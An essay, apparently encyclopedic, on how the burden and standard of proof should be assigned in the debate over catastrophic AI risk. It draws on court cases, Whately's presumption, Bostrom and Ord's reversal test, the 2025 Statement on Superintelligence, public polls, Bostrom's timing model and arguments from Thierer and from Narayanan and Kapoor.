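# Who must prove what in the debate over catastrophic risk from AI

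## What a burden of proof is and who assigns it to whom in the AI debate

A burden of proof is the duty to support a claim, and whoever has that duty loses if they fail to meet it. Courts use the idea to reach a verdict when the evidence is inconclusive, and people use it more loosely in other arguments. It matters a great deal in the debate over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Proponents argue that the risk is serious. Skeptics hold that it is negligible, unproven or too speculative to act on. The two sides disagree about the evidence and about which of them has to supply it.

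In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) writes that the burden of proof for AI, as for any other product or service, "is on the developers/manufacturers". In his view, they must show that a system is safe however capable it is, however customers adapt it and whatever it goes on to learn, in every field where people use it and for as long as they do. The comparison with other products is weak because ordinary practice for software is closer to the opposite of this rule. Yampolskiy himself observes earlier in the paper that software companies typically make users click "Agree" on terms that disclaim all responsibility and guarantee nothing.

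Skeptics seldom state their side as a rule of proof, but what they ask for implies one. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, as saying that doomsday scenarios all involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and that the apocalypse would not happen if any one of them failed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who told *El País* in 2024 that the idea of AI escaping control and destroying humanity is "very unlikely and speculative". Neither mentions a burden of proof there, but both remarks leave it to the person who predicts catastrophe to make the case. The computer scientist Stuart Russell included a blunter version in his list of "instantly regrettable remarks" by AI researchers. It says that horses have superhuman strength and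 nobody worries about proving that they are safe, so nobody need worry about proving that AI is safe. Russell chose the remark because he thought it was a bad one, so it is a poor guide to what careful skeptics believe.

### How courts divide the burden

The term "burden of proof" covers two duties that lawyers distinguish. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a claim to deserve an answer. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

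The burden of persuasion can decide a case when the evidence is close, as it did in a dispute over school fees that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The public schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, had offered a boy with learning disabilities a place in either of two middle schools. His parents thought he needed smaller classes, enrolled him in a private school and asked the county to pay. An administrative judge found the evidence close, ruled that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and decided for the county. A federal court then moved the burden to the county. The same judge reconsidered the case with only that change, found the evidence in "equipoise", and decided for the parents.

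The Supreme Court put the burden of proof back on the parents, because the party who seeks relief normally carries it. One of the treatises it relied on explains that a plaintiff "generally seeks to change the present state of affairs" and should expect to bear the risk of failing. The Court added that very few cases are so evenly balanced that the burden decides them. That is less reassuring about AI than about lawsuits, because much of the argument over AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

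A decision-maker can also assign the burden of persuasion without calling it that. The U.S. Department of Labor once had a "true doubt" rule for claims such as those of miners with black lung disease, under which the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court treated this as shifting the burden of persuasion to whoever opposed the claim, and rejected the rule. "When in doubt, don't release the model" and "when in doubt, don't regulate" are rules of the same type.

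In criminal law the stakes are higher. In the best-known English case, nobody disputed that Reginald Woolmington, aged 21, had killed his estranged wife. In December 1934 he took a sawn-off gun to the house where she was staying. He said that he had meant to frighten her by threatening suicide and that the gun went off by accident. The trial judge told the jury that the Crown had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she died at his hands, and that Woolmington then had to show it was an accident. He was convicted and sentenced to death. The House of Lords rejected the judge's instruction in *Woolmington v. DPP* (1935). Viscount Sankey said that the prosecution must prove guilt, except in cases of insanity or where a statute provides otherwise, and that the prisoner goes free if the evidence as a whole leaves a reasonable doubt. *Golden Thread of British Justice*, a summary of the case, takes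 its title from this passage.

Sankey also complained that older law books had used "onus" in two senses, "sometimes meaning the next move" in the process of proving and sometimes "the conclusion of the whole matter". In the AI debate, someone who publishes an alarming experiment and says the burden has shifted to the skeptics may well be right in the first sense, but it doesn't follow that the skeptics lose if doubt remains.

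An employment case shows the two senses coming apart step by step. A woman whom a Texas state agency had passed over for promotion and later dismissed sued for sex discrimination, and the U.S. Supreme Court in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) set out who had to do what:

1. She had to show that she was qualified for an available position and that the agency had rejected her in circumstances suggesting discrimination. The Court called this burden "not onerous". Meeting it created a presumption in her favor, that is, something a court takes as true until someone shows otherwise.
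2. The agency had to produce evidence of a lawful reason. Its director testified that the three people he had dismissed did not work well together. He did not have to convince the court that this was his real motive. A clear and reasonably specific explanation was enough to remove the presumption.
3. The next move returned to her, and she could try to show that the explanation was a pretext.

Throughout, she bore the burden of persuading the court that the agency had discriminated on purpose. The justices unanimously overruled an appeals court that had required the agency to prove its reasons.

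Arguments about AI can follow the same sequence. If a proponent describes a route to catastrophe and supports it with an experiment, the skeptic should answer, and "this is science fiction" isn't an answer. If the skeptic identifies a specific flaw in the experiment, the proponent has to address it. But a public debate has no judge to say when the exchange is over or who loses a tie, so it easily turns into what philosophers call burden tennis, in which each side keeps insisting that the other has the burden of proof.

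The burden of proof is also separate from the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be. In American civil cases the standard is normally a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely true than not; in criminal cases it is proof beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) concerned a food distributor that had not paid its sales representatives overtime. Nobody disputed that the law put the burden on the company to show that the representatives fell under an exemption. The company had lost because the lower courts demanded "clear and convincing" proof, a standard between the other two. The Supreme Court lowered the standard to a preponderance and sent the case back, leaving the burden on the company.

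### Four claims that the debate runs together

In the overtime case, the workers sued, but the company had to prove the exemption. One dispute can contain several claims, and different parties may have to prove different ones. People who argue about "AI risk" may be arguing about any of four claims: that catastrophe is likely, that its probability is more than negligible, that a particular system is safe to release, or that governments should restrict development.

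Proponents who claim that catastrophe is likely must provide evidence for it. But many say only that the risk is too large to ignore, which is a much weaker claim, and an argument can refute the first claim without refuting the second. For example, someone could agree completely with Mitchell's "very unlikely" and still think that a very unlikely extinction deserves precautions. Shermer's chain of contingencies has the same limit. Ten steps that are each 90 percent likely, given the ones before, still have about a 35 percent chance of all happening, so we can't infer much from the length of a chain without estimating the probability of each step.

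Skeptics can acquire a burden here too. A skeptic who says "you haven't convinced me" has asserted almost nothing and owes little beyond a fair hearing. One who says that the risk is negligible has made a claim about the world, and a rather confident one, and owes reasons for it just as a proponent would. (Whether the prediction of catastrophe is so extraordinary that it needs unusually strong evidence is a further dispute.)

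Yampolskiy is discussing the claim that a given system is safe to release, and the natural party to support that claim is the company that wants to release it. He adds in passing that developers are "frequently AI Risk skeptics". Some are, but this overlap makes a duty that comes with selling a product look like a duty that comes with holding an opinion. A developer who accepts that AI could be catastrophic still has to show that its own product is safe, while a professor who doubts the extinction scenario and sells no AI system has no such duty.

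The rule in *Schaffer* would put the burden of proof on whoever asks the government to restrict AI development, since that person seeks the change. They would have to show both that the risk is real and that the proposed restriction would reduce it. But one can also describe the companies as the party changing the present state of affairs, and the same rule would then put the burden on them.

Vague terms for the outcome add to the confusion. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" risk without saying whether they mean different things, and they propose keeping "existential" for human extinction. They also separate two routes to disaster: accidents or misuse, such as a small group using AI to make a biological weapon, and AI systems that pursue their own goals against human interests. Good evidence that AI helps people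 build weapons supports a claim about mass death but gives very little support to the claim that AI systems will escape human control.

### Belief and action

Suppose a juror in Woolmington's trial thought Woolmington had probably murdered his wife. The belief would have been reasonable, because after his arrest Woolmington had told the police "I done it" and spoken of jealousy. The juror would still have had to acquit. Evidence determines what a person should believe, but a court must also follow a rule about how sure it has to be before it takes a particular action against a prisoner.

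American civil law makes the same adjustment. In *E.M.D. Sales*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the ordinary standard splits the risk of error roughly equally between the parties, and that courts may require stronger proof when the government wants to take "unusual coercive action" against an individual, such as removing someone's citizenship. The standard rises because of what the government proposes to do, even when the facts are no harder to establish than those in a wage dispute.

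The burden of proof for a belief can differ from the burden of proof for an action, and in AI it often should. A legislator may think catastrophe improbable and still vote for mandatory testing, just as people leave a building when the alarm rings although most alarms are false. Another may think catastrophe quite probable and vote against a moratorium because rivals abroad would ignore it. Both positions are consistent. The objection "you can't prove that AI will kill everyone" is about belief, so by itself it doesn't answer a proposal about what to do. How much the harm from each possible mistake should change the standard of proof is a separate question.

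### Arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance treats the lack of proof for one conclusion as proof of the opposite one. Both sides are prone to it. Skeptics may argue that AI is safe because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Russell's list includes a clear example, the argument that machines have never killed millions of people and so, by induction, cannot do so in future. Proponents may argue that AI is dangerous because nobody has shown that it is safe. An example that Yampolskiy uses for another purpose shows why this reasoning fails. He points out that nobody can prove that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone, but it doesn't follow that the dog will bite.

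Failing to find evidence of a danger can be evidence against it, and how strong depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and runs a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect the ability nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1 percent. If the test would detect it only one time in ten, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 9 percent. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence of risk is weaker for superintelligent systems than for existing ones, because superintelligent systems do not exist yet and nobody can test them. That is a reason to be less confident both that they would be dangerous and that they would be safe, so skeptics can't treat the lack of evidence as a clean test result.

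A presumption is a rule for what to do when proof is lacking, so relying on one is not an argument from ignorance. A court that acquits for lack of proof decides how to treat the defendant without finding that he is innocent. Similarly, a regulator may refuse to allow a product that nobody has shown to be safe without claiming that it is dangerous. Someone commits the fallacy by later citing the acquittal as evidence of innocence, or the refusal as evidence of danger.

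### Proofs that nobody can give

Lawyers have long called an impossible burden of proof *probatio diabolica*, or the devil's proof. In a standard example, a company holds a patent on a manufacturing process, and a rival sells the same article. The patent holder must show that the rival used the patented process, but the manufacturing happened out of sight in the rival's factory. Lawmakers usually either reverse the burden, presuming that the rival used the process unless it shows otherwise, or give the patent holder a right to obtain the rival's records.

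Yampolskiy's standard is a devil's proof almost by his own account. He calls it "a very high standard to meet", compares it to the impractical task of proving the pit bull safe, and says that the best anyone can hope for is to show some non-zero probability of safe behavior. Taken literally, the standard would fail every developer, regardless of the system. That amounts to a prohibition, and anyone who wants that result needs to defend it as a prohibition.

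Skeptics can also set a standard of proof that is impossible to meet. If they accept only an actual extinction as proof of an extinction risk, no one warning of the risk can ever meet the standard, and the demand in effect permits anything. Asking for a complete and certain chain of events many years in advance is nearly as strict.

Such claims are hard to prove because they have no limits. If the claim is that a system is "safe in any domain, for any length of use, however much it learns," there is no point at which checking could stop. There might be one if the claim is that the system is "unable to do these specified things, with these safeguards, in this deployment," and a developer could produce evidence for that claim that a regulator could judge. People often blame the difficulty on the impossibility of proving a negative, but some negatives are easy to prove, as anyone can do with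 a tape measure when the claim is that no one in a room is over two meters tall.

### The order of the decisions

Anyone who has to settle a dispute of this kind should first establish the default, the state of affairs that continues if nobody proves anything, because it determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The next step is to decide whether the company must justify building or the government must justify restricting. Only then does it make sense to set the standard of proof, which depends on how improbable the claim is at the outset and how much harm each kind of error would do. The last two decisions are what proponents must show about how a catastrophe would come about and what a developer must show about its own system, including who must hand over evidence that only the developer holds. Regulators of medicines and nuclear reactors have already had to settle most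 of these questions, and legislatures are now doing so for AI.

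## Deciding which state of affairs is the default

Anyone who assigns the burden of proof to the other side has already picked a default. The best-known rule for picking one comes from the English logician Richard Whately. In *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828), he wrote that whatever exists has a presumption in its favor, and that anyone who wants to change it has the burden of proof. He reasoned that a change is not good in itself, so a person who asks for one should say why.

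Whately described a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that one side already stands there and may stay until somebody gives a sufficient reason to move it. He didn't mean that existing arrangements are probably right. The rule protects whatever is already in place, though some critics suspect that he devised it to protect his own religious beliefs. In a debate over nuclear tests, it favors either testing or a ban, depending on which the country already has.

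To apply the rule to AI, we need to know what the existing state of affairs is, which is difficult because "status quo" has two meanings. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), a philosophy paper on human enhancement, distinguishes the present value of some quantity from whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The two are the same for something that isn't changing, but AI is changing, so someone would have to intervene to keep it as it is now.

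### Four candidates for the status quo

Opponents of a slowdown usually treat continued development at the present pace as the default and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to slow it. President Trump, one such opponent, objects that slowing down would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This default is reasonable as a forecast, because development probably will continue if governments do nothing. It is a weaker basis for assigning the burden of proof. Development continues only because people keep buying chips and starting training runs, so companies are still acting even when governments do nothing. Continuing at the present pace also leads to systems very unlike today's.

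Supporters of a pause prefer to treat a world with today's models and no stronger ones as the default. This fits Whately's wording best, since today's models exist and stronger ones don't, and people have some experience of what today's models do. The burden of proof then falls on a developer who wants to train a stronger model. But this state of affairs would last only if somebody enforced it against every company and country that wanted to go further. Today's level is also an arbitrary place to stop, because it depends on when the argument takes place. The same proposal in 2023 would have frozen much weaker models.

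A third group takes as its default a world in which humans remain the most capable agents. In 2023 the political theorist Elke Schwarz told a reporter for Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* that she found it strange that people urge care with artificial general intelligence when they could say that "this is not on the table". The reporter argued that people were debating how to control a superhuman system and had skipped the question of whether anyone wanted one. This default has lasted far longer than the others, and every human institution depends on it. It puts the burden of proof on whoever would build a system that surpasses people, but not on the developer of a narrow tool for finding tumors. It is hard to say where the line between the two is, because computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades and nobody thinks that this ended human control.

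Lawyers and legislators tend to treat existing law as the default. It is written down, so both sides can look it up, and somebody with authority adopted it. Anyone who wants to change the law has the burden of proof, including someone who wants less regulation. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) describes Republican attempts to stop American states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such state laws, and Representative Michael Baumgartner then introduced a bill for a temporary one. Under this default, the people who wanted to block the states had the burden because they were asking for the change. They could answer that the states had changed the law first by passing new laws. Another weakness of this default is that the law may be silent only because no legislature has considered the matter, which is hardly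 a decision to permit something.

### A proposed pause under each default

Suppose a bill would bar companies for two years from training any model stronger than the best one now in use. Suppose also that the evidence about whether this would prevent a catastrophe is evenly balanced.

| Default | Who must prove what | Result if the evidence is even |
|---|---|---|
| Continued development at the present pace | The bill's supporters must show that stronger models are dangerous and that a pause would help | Training continues |
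| Today's models and no stronger ones | Developers must show that it is safe to train the next model | Training stops |
| Humans remain the most capable agents | Developers must show safety, but only for a model that might surpass people | Training stops for that kind of model and continues for lesser ones |
| The law as it stands | Supporters must win over the legislature; once the bill is law, opponents must do so to repeal it | No pause before the bill passes; afterwards the pause runs its course |

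The evidence is the same in every row, yet training continues in one and stops in another. If the default is that humans remain the most capable, the parties must also settle whether the next model might surpass people, and someone has the burden of proof on that question too. A company that had told its investors that superintelligence was close would find it awkward to tell a regulator that its next model was unlikely to surpass people.

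If current law sets the default, the burden of proof shifts from supporters of a pause to its opponents when the pause takes effect. It shifts back when the pause expires, without anyone having to prove anything. Whether a pause ends automatically, or only when someone shows that ending it is safe, may therefore matter as much as whether the bill passes.

### The reversal test

People often prefer an arrangement simply because they already have it. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered each group six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 percent of the group with reliable service chose to keep it, and under 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58 percent chose to keep theirs, and again under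 6 percent chose the other group's. The two groups' tastes may have differed a little, but probably not enough to explain these results.

Bostrom and Ord call an irrational preference of this kind status quo bias, and they devised the reversal test to detect it. Their main example is a safe treatment that would raise human intelligence. The test has four steps:

1. Identify the quantity that a proposal would change, here intelligence, and find someone who thinks that raising it would make things worse overall.
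2. Ask whether lowering it would make things better.
3. If they think that lowering it would also make things worse, they are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction would do harm. Ask them why.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The burden shifts at step 3 because a quantity can take many values and very few of them are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the current value were one. Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to meet it. Evolution may already have tuned the quantity, as it has tuned the size of the human heart. The cost of switching may exceed the benefit, which is a decent reason for Americans not to adopt the metric system. The possible losses may be larger than the possible gains. Or the benefits may go to people who do not exist yet, and on some moral views nobody has a duty to bring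 better-off people into existence.

The quantity that people argue about most in AI is the pace of development. In an Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of American adults, reported by the Los Angeles Times in October 2026, 64 percent said that AI was developing "too fast", 8 percent said "too slow" and 27 percent said "about right". The reversal test is a problem only for the 27 percent, and only if they think that both a faster and a slower pace would be worse, since the other two groups each want to move in one direction. The 27 percent can't argue that evolution tuned the pace of AI, because competition between companies set it for reasons that have little to do with the public's welfare. They might still point to the burden of switching, since slowing down would take new laws and inspectors. The argument about China doesn't help them much. If the American lead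 matters most, then going faster would be better still, so someone who uses the argument should either favor acceleration or explain what is wrong with it.

The test produces a different result if the quantity is the capability of the best models. People who want to freeze it at today's level think that stronger models would make things worse. If they wouldn't also withdraw today's models and go back to those of 2023, they appear to be claiming that AI has just reached its ideal level, and it is now up to them to justify their position. They can say that people have come to rely on today's models, and that stronger ones are riskier. Bostrom and Ord would accept the second reason only if the expected losses exceeded the expected gains, because an uncertain future may also turn out better than anyone predicted. The best answer for supporters of a pause is probably that today's level is a good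 place to wait while researchers learn more, even if it isn't ideal.

Bostrom and Ord also proposed a "double" reversal test, which brings the risks and the switching costs into a single judgment. Applied to AI, the test might begin with a breakthrough that is about to double the pace of development. Governments limit the size of training runs just enough to keep the pace where it was. Years later the effect of the breakthrough wears off, so if the limits stay, AI will develop more slowly than it did before the breakthrough. Someone who would have imposed the limits, but would not lift them later to restore the old pace, has a strong reason to support such limits today, even without a breakthrough. The same reasoning supports acceleration if the breakthrough is replaced with a chip shortage and the limits with a subsidy.

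The reversal test can expose a preference for the present pace that nobody has defended. It cannot show which pace is best, and someone who is consistently reckless can pass it. It also deals only with consequences, not with whether anyone has the right to impose a risk on others. Bostrom and Ord add that the verdict is less clear when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. That caveat applies to superintelligence, which would be about as large a change as anyone has proposed.

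### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a short statement that treats a world without superintelligence as the default. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the statement on the day of its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including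 five Nobel laureates.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell said in the press release that the text was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both descriptions can be right, because a demand for proof works as a ban until someone can meet it.

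How strict the prohibition would be therefore depends on how hard its conditions are to meet. The signatories did not say who would measure the scientific consensus or what evidence scientists should require. If "broad" means nearly unanimous, a few respected dissenters could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely.

The condition about the public requires consent, so no amount of technical evidence would satisfy it. A developer could convince every scientist that its superintelligence was safe and still not be allowed to build it, because voters didn't want it. There is a good case for asking people's consent before transforming their lives, but the signatories would have to argue for that separately from safety.

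### What the public would choose

The institute released a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. It asked how companies should develop "superhuman AI", if at all. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30 percent said never, and another 34 percent said only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

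The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that just 5 percent of respondents wanted such AI "as quickly as possible", and counts them as the supporters of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". But about 11 percent more were content to leave development to normal business processes, which is at least as fair a description of the status quo. By counting only the first group, the institute made support for the present course look about a third of its size.

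The wording may also have influenced the answers. Most respondents had probably not thought much about superhuman AI before, and Bryson Gillette showed them a description first. They read that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Respondents' three favorite approaches were slow and heavily regulated development, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software. Drug makers need permission before they sell anything and software companies generally don't, so many people seem to have endorsed opposite burdens of proof.

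Newer polls by other organizations also show that most Americans want a slower pace, though not a complete stop. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on September 16–18, 2026, for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. That month, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 percent supported temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently banning superintelligence, and 25 percent were opposed.

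These results are compatible because the pollsters asked about different things. A person can want AI for medical research, want to stay ahead of China, and still not want anyone to build a superintelligence. Of the four defaults, the one closest to these results is a world in which humans remain the most capable agents. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

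The preference dates back to at least 2023, when the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned two YouGov polls. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in one poll, of 1,001 Americans, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In the other, of 1,118 Americans, 63 percent said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, Vox reported.

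A proponent can cite these polls to show that the public wants a different default. The polls are poor evidence that people expect a catastrophe, let alone that one is coming. Some of the people who want AI to slow down are probably worried about their wages. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, while 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.

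### Surgery for a fatal condition

Twenty years after the reversal test, Bostrom (2026) disputed the idea that waiting is safe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and everyone else will eventually die too. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, whereas Bostrom compares it to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it.

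His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left to live. He assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how well the medicine works. If success meant 60 more years instead of 1,400, it would be 33 percent, which is still far more risk than most people would tolerate from a new technology.

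Bostrom is right that there is no "risk-free baseline". Anyone who wants to stop at today's models, or to keep humans the most capable agents, has to count the people superintelligence might have saved. Even Haggstrom, in his critical reply *Full speed ahead*, agrees that one should weigh the gains as well as the losses.

But the 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it isn't an argument against a pause, which only delays the launch. Bostrom's more detailed models allow for waiting while research makes the launch safer. In these models, it is best to launch at once if the risk is already low, and in most other cases to wait for some period under ten years. His assumptions also allow a rough estimate of how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. If people have 40 years left on average and a constant risk of death, that risk is 2.5 percent a year. Suppose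 the chance of catastrophe is now 20 percent. A year's delay is then worth it if it lowers that chance to about 18 percent or less. People can use evidence to argue about whether a particular pause would do so.

Critics have raised other objections online. One starts from Bostrom's remark that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that the launch would kill. On that reading, his simplest model favors killing 97 percent of people today so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years, because this raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Almost nobody would accept that trade. In Bostrom's own case everyone faces the same gamble, but the objection does show that average life expectancy leaves out something important. Critics also object that patients consent to surgery, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone,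 including people who had refused. Polls suggest that many would refuse.

The model also counts only people who are alive now. Including the later generations that extinction would prevent changes the result a great deal, as Bostrom acknowledges. He cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can in theory be best if they reduce the risk of extinction. In the preface to a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors affect which timeline would be best.

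In the comparison with surgery, the surgeon still has the burden of proof. A patient's illness is a reason to operate only if there is evidence that the operation works, and nobody has performed this one before. The claim that superintelligence would cure aging is about as speculative as the claim that it would kill everyone. A skeptic who dismisses the prediction of extinction because it concerns machines that don't exist should be equally doubtful about the 1,400 years.

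### Whether any default is neutral

None of the four defaults is neutral, and people can easily argue in a circle with any of them. For example, someone might say that development should continue because nobody has proved it dangerous, and that critics have the burden of proof because development should continue. A supporter of a pause can make the same mistake in reverse. A government can't avoid the problem by having no default, because until it decides, companies are either training stronger models or not. The only people who don't need a default are those who are just estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

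Choosing a default doesn't assume the conclusion if the reasons for choosing it don't depend on whether AI is dangerous. One check is whether its supporters would accept it when it works against them. If someone opposed new state AI laws in 2025 because people who want a change must justify it, they should have asked the members of Congress who wanted to override the states for an equally good justification.

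It also helps to match the default to the decision. For a vote on a bill, current law is the natural choice, since both sides accept the legislature's authority before they know who will win. But current law determines only which side has to find the votes. A company deciding whether to train a stronger model can't justify doing so by pointing out that it is legal. Today's models are the better starting point for that decision, because the company is proposing to go beyond them. When a whole society is deciding whether to have superintelligence, the obvious starting point is a world without it. The present pace of development is most useful as a forecast, because any proposal has to be compared with what would happen without that proposal.

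If the parties still can't agree on a default, they can assess the arguments under each side's proposed default. If the case for a pause succeeds even when its supporters have the burden of proof, or the case against a pause succeeds even when the developers have it, the result doesn't depend on which default they choose. If each side wins only under its own default, the evidence isn't strong enough to settle the matter, and they will have to argue about whose conduct needs justifying and which mistake would be worse.

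## Deciding whether building or restricting needs the justification

Two people who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still disagree about who must prove what. One may hold that people are free to build unless someone shows they are doing harm. The other may hold that nobody may put strangers in grave danger without getting their consent or proving that the danger is not real. These views about what people owe one another do much to explain whether someone thinks building or restricting needs the justification.

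### Permissionless innovation

The policy analyst Adam Thierer is a prominent defender of the freedom to build. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he wrote that experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default" and that those who favor precautionary regulation bear the burden of proof. He contrasted this with the precautionary principle, which he described as the belief that an innovation should wait until its developers can prove it will cause no harm.

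One of Thierer's reasons is liberty. "Permissionless innovation is just about freedom," he said in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*. His other reason is that people learn by trial and error, so a rule that prevents errors also prevents learning. His main example is the internet. Commercial use of it was illegal until 1989, and in 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that sending email for profit over its predecessor was "both anti-social and illegal". He thinks that whoever made this rule meant well but couldn't imagine what they were preventing.

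The argument from learning works only for mistakes that people survive. Competitors can learn from a failed online shop, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. The argument from liberty doesn't have this weakness, but its defenders have to explain why a builder's freedom should outweigh the freedom of the people they might kill.

Thierer applied his view to AI in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), but allowed an exception. He would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and he thinks autonomous weapons qualify. Because of the "or", an extinction risk would seem to qualify however improbable it was. But he also requires critics to prove a risk, not just hypothesize it, and he accepts controls on weapons because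 the danger is "abundantly clear". In practice, then, critics can't use the exception until they have mostly shown that the risk is real.

Many supporters of precaution ask for less than Thierer suggests. Todt and Lujan (2014) describe the basic idea as regulating a technology when there are "reasonable indications" that it might seriously damage health or the environment. Under this version, critics have a burden of production, and the developer must respond once they meet it. Todt and Lujan also reject the general claim that precaution makes innovation falter, but accept that it can redirect innovation and hurt particular fields.

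### Restricting freedom because of a disputed forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different argument, about when a government may legitimately use its power. They made it in July 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for the newsletter they write together. It has five steps:

1. A liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".
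2. A government that restricts AI because of a forecast must therefore be able to explain the forecast to the public. This matters most when the costs are high and fall unevenly. A ban on openly released models, for example, would hurt the people and companies that benefit from them.
3. A forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic: similar past events, a reliable theory of how the event would happen, or personal judgment, perhaps backed by a good track record.
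4. None of these works for human extinction caused by AI. Nothing similar has happened before, and nobody has a theory comparable to the physics that helps scientists estimate the risk from asteroids. A good record on ordinary events says very little about a forecaster's skill with extremely rare ones.
5. Reasonable people can therefore reject any particular estimate, and a government should not restrict AI on the strength of one.

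Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim about track records with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way of grading forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently which one is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger and keep an excellent record.

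They conclude in a footnote that the "burden of evidence" is asymmetric. People who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates and answer the suspicion that these are too high. Whether the estimates are too low needs the same scrutiny only if someone uses low estimates to argue for restrictions.

The argument is a strong one against using precise numbers, but a government can have reasons to restrict a model without forecasting extinction. One such reason would be a test showing that the model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh L. Englander, replying to them on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, objected that if the risk is so hard to estimate, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase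 it. Englander also asked why governments should choose policies that help if the risk is negligible without checking that they would also help if it is high. Both objections are fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor can still rely on step 1, because in their view restricting people needs a justification and leaving them alone doesn't.

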